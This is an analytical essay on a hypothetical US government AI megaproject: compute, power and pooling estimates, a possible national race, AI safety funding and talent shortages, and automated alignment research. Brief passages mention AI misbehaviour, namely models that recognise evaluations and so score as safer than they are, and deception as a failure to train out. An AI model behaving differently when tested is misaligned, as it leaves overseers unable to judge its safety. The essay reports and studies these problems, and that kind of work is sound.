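This is nearly 6,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and 300 times that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known when Berg and Ho were writing.

Berg and Ho's second method started from chip sales. They projected how much American customers would spend with Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and estimated that these customers would buy about $230 billion of hardware a year. By the end of 2027, the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the first method's speed assumptions, the total is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹, which rounds to the 2 × 10²⁹ in their main conclusion.

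Berg and Ho say such a run would happen about two years ahead of schedule. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest run at the end of 2027 would use about 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The time saved depends on which of their three figures the project achieves.

| Size of the project's run | Compared with the trend | Time saved |
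|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5.6 times as large | 1.2 years |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 9 times as large | 1.6 years |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 14 times as large | 1.9 years |

Only the largest figure supports a saving of two years. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling would give the biggest project four to five times as much compute as any company would have alone, even without extra money or power. If compute grows fourfold a year, that saves about one year, so pooling accounts for most of the gain in the first row. Much of the rest comes from using every chip for a single run. Companies need many of those chips for running experiments and serving customers, so the government would have to interrupt both activities for over three months.

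The 2027 date is also tight, because three full years of spending from July 2025, when Epoch AI published the estimate, would end in mid-2028. The calculation works for 2027 only if the project takes over chips that companies had already bought, and chips that arrive in December would be too late for a 100-day run ending that month. No government started such a project in 2025, and one that began in early 2027 would depend almost entirely on data centres that companies had already built or started building.

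### Money, power and trial runs

According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies already spend at least $250 billion a year, more than the government in Berg and Ho's hypothetical scenario would. Stargate, a single private data-centre venture, had commitments of roughly $100 billion a year, about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

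Suppose the government added $244 billion a year to $250 billion of private spending, and chip prices stayed the same. The country could buy about twice as much compute, which is six months' growth at the usual rate of fourfold a year. In practice chip prices would rise, which Berg and Ho leave out, and some investors might withdraw rather than compete with the government. State money would matter much more after a financial crash. If private investors stopped paying, a government could prevent a delay by keeping construction and chip orders going.

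Berg and Ho conclude that electricity would not hold the project up, but their estimate of the power needed looks too low. They estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. An eight-chip H100 server needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. With another 10% for cooling and other overheads, 27 million H100s would need 38 GW. Newer chips do the same work with less power, which on Berg and Ho's assumptions reduces the total to about 18.5 GW. They appear to have then multiplied by 0.4, the share of top speed that the chips reach in training, to get 7.4 GW.

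A chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still uses much more than 40% of its maximum power, because it spends much of the remaining time moving data or waiting for it, and the memory and network equipment stay on. If the servers drew 80% of their rated power, the project would need about 15 GW, twice the published figure.

The simplest source of electricity Berg and Ho suggested was 8.8 GW of new gas plants due to open in 2027, many of them intended for data centres anyway. That would cover 7.4 GW but only about 60% of 15 GW. With 60% of its chips running, the project would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days and save 1.2 years instead of 1.6. They also suggested expanding planned sites in Texas or Pennsylvania by requisitioning electricity from nearby power stations. This would take up to 3% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's for 7.4 GW, and about 7% or 22% for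 15 GW.

Berg and Ho deliberately considered a single site, though power would be easier to find if training were spread across several. Paying for the power would be easy, since 15 GW of gas plants would cost about $16 billion at the price they use. But power stations larger than 3 GW have usually taken around five years to build, so the project would need to build unusually fast or take electricity from other users.

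Trial runs would add time, which Berg and Ho mention but leave out of the calculation. Methods that work on a small model can fail on a large one, and this project would jump to 300 or 500 times the previous record. Berg and Ho suspect that similar problems partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. A cluster this large could do a run of a tenth the size in ten days, but working out what had gone wrong and fixing it would take longer. Companies on the normal trend do trial runs too, so only the extra ones would reduce the time saved. If the bigger jump needed four more months of trial runs, a saving of 1.2 years would shrink to about ten months.

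The gain in capability would be smaller still, because training methods are improving too. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective. The effective size of a run then grows twelvefold a year, so a project with 5.6 times the normal compute is only about eight months ahead. If methods improve tenfold a year, the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues list, the lead is less than six months. Four months of extra trials would use up about half of the eight-month lead and most of the shorter one. Pooling the companies' secrets would recover some of that time. If combining their best methods doubled efficiency, the project would gain another three months in the twelvefold case.

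### Powers that only a government has

Competition law restricts agreements between rival companies to merge their computers and research. A government could exempt the companies, as happened with penicillin makers during the Second World War, or compel them to pool their resources. Pooling saves the most time in Epoch AI's estimate, so making it possible is probably the most valuable thing a state could contribute.

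A government can also speed up the project by putting its orders ahead of other customers'. America's Defense Production Act allows this, and officials used the act over 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Berg and Ho. The Manhattan Project had a similar power. But priority orders make other buyers wait, because they don't increase the supply of chips or gas turbines. Those buyers could include other American AI developers or electricity companies.

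Faster permits would help more, because they can increase the total supply. A federal order of July 2025 already promises faster permits for data centres, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The government did not have to take over any company to do this, so the time saved is not a reason for a megaproject. Federal permits also do little about the local opposition that has stopped many data centres.

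Supporters of a state project emphasise security most. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and protect. Aschenbrenner's proposals include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, and armed protection for data centres. These measures could delay a rival's system, but they wouldn't make the American one arrive sooner, and most would slow its researchers down. Stolen secrets may have saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two, similar to the 1.2 years that Epoch AI's first method gives an AI project.

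A state might also be useful as a large, demanding customer, as the American military was for radar. It can play this role through ordinary contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### Would one project be faster than several?

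People who favour a single project point out that competing companies hide discoveries from each other and solve the same problems separately. Suppose five equal companies share nothing. Merging them would give the new project five times the research effort of any one company, and with a duplication parameter of 0.5, it would progress 2.2 times as fast. But companies also learn from each other's products and publications, and hire each other's staff. If most discoveries already spread within months, each company benefits from the work of all five, and merging them would add much less.

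A merger would also put fewer people in charge of choosing a direction. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of backing the approach that turns out best, the chance that at least one does is 83%. A single project would have a 30% chance if it backed one approach and a 51% chance if it backed two. Scherer's example of missile heat sinks suggests that teams under one leadership tend to think alike. Japan's Fifth Generation project had the same weakness.

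Competition may also speed up work. The Human Genome Project moved its target completion date forward by two years within months of a private rival appearing. A national AI project would have no domestic rival, but a foreign rival might speed it up, as the Soviet Union did with Apollo.

One project can contain several teams pursuing different methods, as the Manhattan Project did early on, when nobody knew which approach would work. The search for better training methods is at a similar stage. A very large training run needs more centralization because thousands of chips have to work together on the same model, much as the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development kept radar in one laboratory. A government could therefore pool chips for the largest runs and leave the research teams separate. This would keep much of the benefit of competition, although the teams would still have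 to persuade the same officials to give them computing time.

Hiring is another weakness of a state project. Many AI researchers in America are foreign citizens, who may not qualify for security clearances, and some Americans would refuse to do secret work for the military or to accept government pay. Clearances can take months, and if researchers had to wait six months before starting, the project would lose about half the year that pooling saves. Secrecy would also prevent university researchers and small companies from checking the project's results or building on them.

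Aschenbrenner sees political control as a reason for a state project, because elected governments, unlike companies, have courts and legislatures to restrain them. He would like the Senate to confirm the project's leaders. But politicians can change a research programme for reasons unrelated to its progress. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has proposed letting political appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, choose which proposals get federal money. Thousands of scientists objected. At a congressional hearing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said too few applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas. Members of Congress asked him why the National Science Foundation was holding back nearly $1 billion in grants, and he said he did not know the details.

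These drawbacks would grow over time, whereas pooling compute gives a one-time gain. Suppose a merged project starts with 4.5 times the compute of the leading company, but then grows threefold a year instead of fourfold because investors and customers have left. It would lose its advantage in about five years, or in about two if it grew only twofold a year. One project is therefore likely to be faster for a single huge training run in the next year or two. For a longer effort that depends on finding new methods, several competing developers could easily do better.

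### What governments have done

The American government has not started a Manhattan Project for AI, though MeriTalk reports that officials have compared the Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The mission's purpose is to apply AI to science, not to build more advanced AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) says the mission aims to double America's scientific productivity, with research on subjects such as nuclear energy, critical minerals and chip design.

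In July 2026 the White House announced over $5 billion for Genesis from more than 15 agencies, and the Department of Energy selected its first 278 projects. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of the selected projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The winners will get access to AI models that companies supply, so in this programme the government is a user of advanced AI.

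The 278 projects share up to $293 million, according to MeriTalk, rather than the $5 billion. That averages about $1 million per project. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the Department of Energy is putting over $250 million from its own budget into the awards. The largest award is $60 million over three years, for nuclear energy. Selection does not guarantee funding, because the department can still withdraw during negotiations.

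Even the full $5 billion is only 2% of what Berg and Ho's project would spend in a year. Some of it would otherwise have gone to other research. Kratsios told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall. An allied version exists on a small scale. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* reports that the Department of Energy agreed to a $1 billion partnership with Japan in June.

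In autumn 2026 President Trump took two steps that sound like the start of a megaproject. On 29 September he signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", though the legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

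So far the Force has focused more on overseeing AI than on building it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force is also setting up a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier order, in June, encouraged developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The government is thus learning more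 about what the companies are doing, which it would need to know before any merger, but it has not pooled their chips or staff.

China's government has been spending on AI for longer. In 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its third national chip fund, created in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a separate AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan followed in early 2025. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on getting companies and public services to use AI. The chip fund could eventually ease China's shortage of compute, but none of these programmes merges the country's AI developers into a single project.

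### Would a national race leave less time for safety?

The most serious objection to a state project is that it could provoke other countries into starting their own. Crash programmes have done this before. Stalin ordered a full-scale bomb programme after Hiroshima, and fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computers helped DARPA win money for Strategic Computing, though the Japanese project was much less threatening than it looked. Critics of the US-China commission complained that it had called for a race with little evidence that China was running one.

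Suppose an American company would otherwise build a dangerously capable system in 2032, and a Chinese company would follow in 2033. A state project brings the American date forward to 2031. If China does not react, the United States has a two-year lead and could spend eighteen months making its system safe before using it. But if China starts its own crash programme and finishes in mid-2031, the lead is only six months. Researchers everywhere would also have a year less to learn how to control such systems.

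Aschenbrenner replies that the race will happen anyway, and that private companies are badly placed to slow down when it gets dangerous because each knows that a competitor may overtake it if it stops to test a model. A merged project would have no domestic competitor and could "spend some of our lead" on safety. He also argues that good security is essential, because an American pause achieves little if China has already stolen the model and can continue developing it.

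This is a good argument against leaving several American companies to race each other, but it depends on the project being far enough ahead to slow down or stop. On the figures above, pooling would put an American project between a few months and a year further ahead. A Chinese crash programme or a single theft could cancel that out. The project's leaders would also have to be willing to stop. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb, yet it kept going at full speed after Germany surrendered. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government would make these decisions well.

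## How quickly can alignment research absorb more money?

Funding for AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the number of researchers has been growing by only 20% to 30% a year. Experienced people are scarce, so much of the new money will probably go to compute and higher pay, and some will stay unspent until someone can use it.

### A crash programme already under way

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In August alone it committed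 $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

A sixfold rise in two years is slower than OSRD's 23-fold rise but much faster than the NIH doubling. The grantmaking also has the urgency of a crash programme, because its head thinks AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years.

Coefficient Giving now makes bigger grants and decides on them faster. Its staff spend less time investigating each proposal, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, they approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff also encourage organisations they already fund to ask for more. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is due to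 get over $70 million for two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million for three years, more than twice what it received in the previous four.

The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Resolution aims to give people good reasons to trust a very capable system before anyone trains it. It reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The basic grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs, which is sensible because nobody knows yet how much money it can absorb.

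Government programmes are much smaller. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Other governments, companies and charities had helped raise the total to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects include work by economists at Yale and MIT on rules and incentives for AI systems.

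The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) add up to about $550 million from the main funders in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 estimates include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

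### How much money is there for each researcher?

About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 620 in 2025, with perhaps another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical workforce has grown by 21% a year since 2010. Since 2022 it has grown by about 27% a year. A commenter on the analysis estimated that research to make AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, and Tadepalli's figure for research staff was far higher, at 2.4-fold a year. Both rates are faster than the growth in technical safety staff, so alignment is probably a shrinking share of AI research.

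These counts are rough, since they cover organisations known for AI safety and miss many university researchers. They also include only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, whereas another report put its safety team at around 200. The difference probably depends on who counts as a safety researcher, which can mean anyone from an alignment theorist to someone who stops users generating illegal images. Olson (March 2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

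There is no good public figure for what the companies spend on alignment. Their researchers' compute may cost more than their salaries, so multiplying the number of staff by typical pay could miss most of the spending. The table therefore covers only Coefficient Giving's commitments. Its researcher numbers for 2024 and 2026 are calculated from the 2025 count, assuming 21% growth.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
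|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | $168 million | $351 million | $1 billion |
| Technical safety researchers | 510 | 620 | 750 |
| Commitments per researcher | $330,000 | $570,000 | $1.3 million |

Commitments per researcher thus quadrupled in two years, but spending has risen less because many large grants cover several years. If organisations spend half of each grant in the year they get it and half in the next, they spent $260 million in 2025, or $420,000 per researcher, and will spend about $675 million in 2026, or $900,000 per researcher. Some of this money pays for security specialists and trainees who are not included in the researcher count.

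The workforce may have grown faster than 21% in 2026, but keeping commitments per researcher at their 2025 level would have required about 1,770 people, nearly three times the 2025 count. There is no sign of such rapid growth.

More money per researcher is useful if it pays for experiments the researcher could not otherwise run. Suppose a researcher used to cost $420,000 a year, made up of $300,000 in pay, $70,000 in compute and $50,000 in overheads. If the total rises to $900,000, pay rises to $450,000 and overheads stay the same, $400,000 is left for compute, nearly six times as much as before. If pay instead rises to $750,000, only $100,000 is left. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more money for both pay and compute, but hasn't published how they divide it.

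Resolution will spend heavily on pay and compute. Its pay is well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, though it won't match the shares AI companies give their staff. It wants a lot of compute mainly because it plans to automate much of its research. If its basic grant lasted three years and it had 40 staff on average, it would spend $900,000 per person each year. The full $160 million would raise that to $1.3 million.

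Higher pay adds to alignment research when it persuades someone to leave other work, such as making AI more capable. Otherwise it mostly raises the cost of the same work, as Goolsbee found in American science. Alignment has an advantage because AI companies employ many people with the right skills. But those companies pay extremely well, so a non-profit that offers enough to attract these people may have to raise everyone else's pay too.

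### Too few experienced people

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, says the main limit on AI safety research is talent rather than money. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider article. Barnes would like METR to be many times larger and thinks it could raise the money, but can't find enough suitable people.

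Other organisations also plan to grow quickly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, would go from 15 researchers to over 30 within a year. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch. If the technical workforce grows by 21% a year from 620, it will gain about 130 people in the first year. Resolution and FAR.AI alone hope to add a combined total of roughly 35 to 55 staff a year, around a third of that increase.

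The shortage begins with founders. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and in September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* to find people who would start ambitious new organisations. A founder has to choose a worthwhile research direction, hire good people and persuade them to leave secure jobs. Few people have done all this in alignment, which was a tiny field ten years ago.

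A new organisation can draw on the same small group, as Resolution did. Its founding team came from AISI's Alignment Team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a research non-profit that had about eight staff in 2025. Resolution acknowledges that too few experienced researchers are available for founding teams and that "we may contribute to this shortage" by trying to recruit the same people. Much of its initial staff was therefore already doing alignment research, and AISI has to replace the people it lost.

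Bringing these researchers together could still speed up their work. Resolution's founders think ideas from different parts of alignment theory will fill gaps in each other. Separate organisations that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years, whereas people in the same building can talk every day. This benefit is plausible, though more frequent visits would provide some of it without a new organisation.

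There is no similar shortage of beginners. Research fellowships, which give newcomers a few months of training and supervised work, expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But graduates need someone to help them choose problems and notice mistakes, and experienced researchers have little time for this. Employers therefore look for people who already need little supervision.

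Suppose 150 people in the field can supervise, and each can take on two newcomers at a time for two years. The field can then train only 150 people a year, however many want to join. If the first of them need another three years before they can supervise anyone, money spent on training in 2026 won't add supervisors until 2031. A funder can help sooner by hiring assistants and managers to free up supervisors' time, or by recruiting experienced scientists from other fields, as Tsimerman's institute will try to do. Myers's research on the NIH suggests that persuading scientists to change direction is expensive, but a mathematician who is already worried about AI may need less persuading.

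Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits that this could reduce opportunities for them. This makes sense for an organisation that expects superintelligence within a few years. But if superintelligence turns out to be fifteen years away, the field will have trained too few people while it had the money. However, if the field trains thousands of beginners without creating jobs for them, it could repeat some of the NIH's mistakes.

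### Who decides where the money goes?

Funders are also short of staff. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. In a May 2026 recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff estimated that each new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Hiring one fewer usually meant that money went unspent for another year. Too few people had applied, so Coefficient Giving extended the deadline.

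The writer Scott Alexander objected in the comments that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, hires people for a month or two to evaluate such organisations and gives away millions of dollars on their advice. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

The appeal's author replied that some of these organisations want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, and that others could do useful work with the money, but less than the alternatives would. Some were waiting for staff to review them. Coefficient Giving also spends much of its time identifying missing projects and recruiting founders for them, which takes far more work than choosing among applications.

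This partly answers Alexander by explaining why hiring more grantmakers could produce better projects. But even on this account, good organisations sometimes wait because nobody has time to read their requests. A funder could reasonably respond to those delays with a quick, smaller grant, then investigate properly before committing tens of millions.

Other funders may find this even harder. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, or one for every $14 million it expects to commit in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million. They will have to make a few very large grants or rely heavily on other people's judgement.

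The Alignment Project is evidence that some researchers still lack money. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million contribution would pay for more projects that experts had already vetted. If the other 41 shortlisted projects were as expensive as the average winner, funding them all would have cost at most £18 million, or about $24 million. Reviewers presumably rejected some because they were weak, but the extra money could still have started more research quickly, because these applicants already had plans and, in many cases, university jobs. But $24 million is 2.4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so universities would need many more good proposals to absorb a large share of the new money.

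### Access to compute and the strongest models

A grant can pay for chips and for the use of models that companies sell, but it can't buy access to models they keep internal. This matters because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, and those systems may also be the best research assistants. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute.

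Resolution expects AI companies to demand good security before they share unreleased models, and some companies may not be free to share them at all. Large organisations can afford security more easily. If security cost $6 million a year, for example, it would cost $600,000 per person in a group of ten but $100,000 per person in a group of sixty. This requirement could therefore push funders towards a few large organisations, even if smaller ones have better ideas.

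Researchers inside an AI company don't have outsiders' problem of getting access, but they have to compete with the company's other projects for compute. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, an unusually large commitment to a problem that few people were working on.

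Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A few days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The sources also said that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20% or spread it over the four years.

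OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This did not directly answer the complaint, because the original announcement had promised the compute for work on controlling superintelligence, and "safety" could also include making current products harder to misuse. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check either promise.

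The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute OpenAI had already secured. If the company's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI later reported, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 9% of the total a year later and less than 1% after four years. An alignment team that needs to test each new generation of models would want a share of current compute instead, and a way to get it even when the company is short of chips for its products.

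### Money that depends on share prices

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. The estimate assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that the new donors give away 10% of their assets a year. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than the main funders are together expected to give in 2026.

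Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. But Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose.

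Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow before this money arrives, because they need time to hire and make plans. It argues that a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. That is convincing if the money arrives, but otherwise organisations that have doubled their staff may have to cut them, much as laboratories did after the NIH doubling.

A fall in AI share prices could cause this. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how much investors think those companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude had put it at 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and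 Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also have much of their wealth invested in AI.

A crash might slow AI development too, giving alignment researchers more time just as they lost funding. But AI companies would still have their chips and their best models, and a government might keep paying for development for military reasons. Funders could reduce the risk by selling some AI shares early and setting aside enough cash for the grants they have already promised.

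## Can alignment research be split up or handed to AI?

AI agents can already do some alignment research more cheaply than people, and a funder can run as many copies of them as the budget allows. So far, the agents have succeeded mainly on problems where researchers can score how well a method works. People still have to choose what to measure, develop new concepts and judge whether a model is safe, and it is unclear to what extent money can speed up that work.

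### Ideas that have to wait for other ideas

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, thinks some alignment research must be done in order, because one idea has to mature before anyone can see the next. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could work on at the same time. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

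A team of 184 could finish this work in 25 years, and adding a thousand more researchers would not make it any faster. If AGI were 26 years away, a project that brought it forward by two years would leave only 24 years for the work, which is too few even if the project also completed all 900 of the other person-years.

Soares compares the slow part of alignment research to developing general relativity, which took Einstein about eight years. A field may also have to replace its basic concepts, sometimes after a new generation has grown up with them and noticed their flaws. If alignment has to replace its concepts three times, five years will not be enough on any budget. Soares also says that talented newcomers usually start in a direction of their own instead of speeding up someone else's.

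That last habit may be useful, because more directions mean more chances of an early success. Suppose a new line of theory takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of success each year. Ten independent lines would then produce their first success in three years on average. If every line instead needs 20 years of groundwork and then another ten years on average, the first success would take an average of 21 years. New ideas therefore save a lot of time only if some of them can mature quickly.

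Nobody knows how long the groundwork for alignment takes. Soares's 25 years is an invented figure, and general relativity is famous partly because it was unusual. Einstein also had help with the mathematics, notably from Marcel Grossmann. The argument is good evidence that adding researchers may save little time, but it doesn't show that adding them would save no time at all.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is discouraging, though. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online essay, expresses doubt that even 40 well-funded leading scientists could solve alignment in a few years. One commenter replied that the theory of the bomb was much further advanced when its crash programme began. To work out when a bomb would be ready, physicists mainly had to divide the amount of uranium-235 it needed by the rate at which they could separate it. Alignment researchers have no similar calculation.

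### Work that divides well

The usual reply to Soares is that most current alignment research is experimental, and experiments are easy to split among researchers. Soares agrees that a very large team could study a model's behaviour in parallel. The table roughly ranks four lines of work from easiest to hardest to divide.

| Line of work | What people can do at the same time | What has to come first |
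|---|---|---|
| Reducing known failures, such as deception | Try hundreds of training methods | A definition of the failure and a way to score it |
| Interpretability, or reading what is going on inside a model | Study different parts of a model | A good way to describe what the parts do |
| Scalable oversight, or supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | Test many schemes on today's models | A scheme that works even when the supervisor can't follow everything |
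| Theory of how models learn | Pursue rival theories and prove separate theorems | The right concepts and definitions |

Research can become easier to divide as it matures. Working out how to interpret a new type of model may take a few people several years, but thousands could then apply their method. One commenter on Soares's note pointed out that technology advances faster in wartime because engineering work is easy to divide. Another replied that alignment is still "very far from being a well-specified engineering problem", though a large engineering effort could be useful once it becomes one.

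Alignment might also be possible without a complete theory. If researchers can make each model safe enough to help them align a slightly more capable one, they may need only practical methods that work on the next model. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes using AI to speed up safety research as the leading companies' main alignment strategy. The strategy depends on researchers being able to tell at each step whether their methods have worked.

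### How would anyone know that a method had worked?

When the Manhattan Project tested its plutonium bomb in July 1945, observers could see that it worked. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test for a very capable model, because they can't safely put it in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain that researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model. Someone must judge what this evidence implies about the model's behaviour in untested situations.

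A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, so a model that is better at spotting tests could get the same score as a safer one. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. But OpenAI warns in its safety report that Astra's ability to recognise tests limits what such results show.

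This weakens the case for parallel paths, because a funder who pays for many approaches needs a way to pick one that works. Suppose a funder backs ten independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of working, and tests them all. Every working approach passes the test, but some that don't work may pass too, and the funder chooses at random among those that pass.

| Share of bad approaches that pass the test | Chance of choosing one that works, out of ten | Chance of choosing one that works, out of twenty |
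|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 88% |
| 3% | 58% | 74% |
| 30% | 27% | 27% |

With the worst of these tests, doubling the number of approaches doesn't help, because it adds false successes as quickly as real ones. Cutting the share of bad approaches that pass the test from 30% to 3% more than doubles the chance of success. A funder with a poor test should therefore improve it before paying for more approaches. Developers can sometimes use several safety methods on the same model instead of choosing one, but this helps only if the methods fail in different situations.

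Most sciences survive bad judgements because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this correction, since a developer who wrongly believes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Trial and error still works for today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, but it becomes dangerous once a single failure could be catastrophic.

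### AI agents as alignment researchers

If experienced researchers are scarce, a funder can pay for copies of AI researchers instead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an early test in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

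Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, or a combined 800 hours of work. They cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing for their experiments. At that price, $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours.

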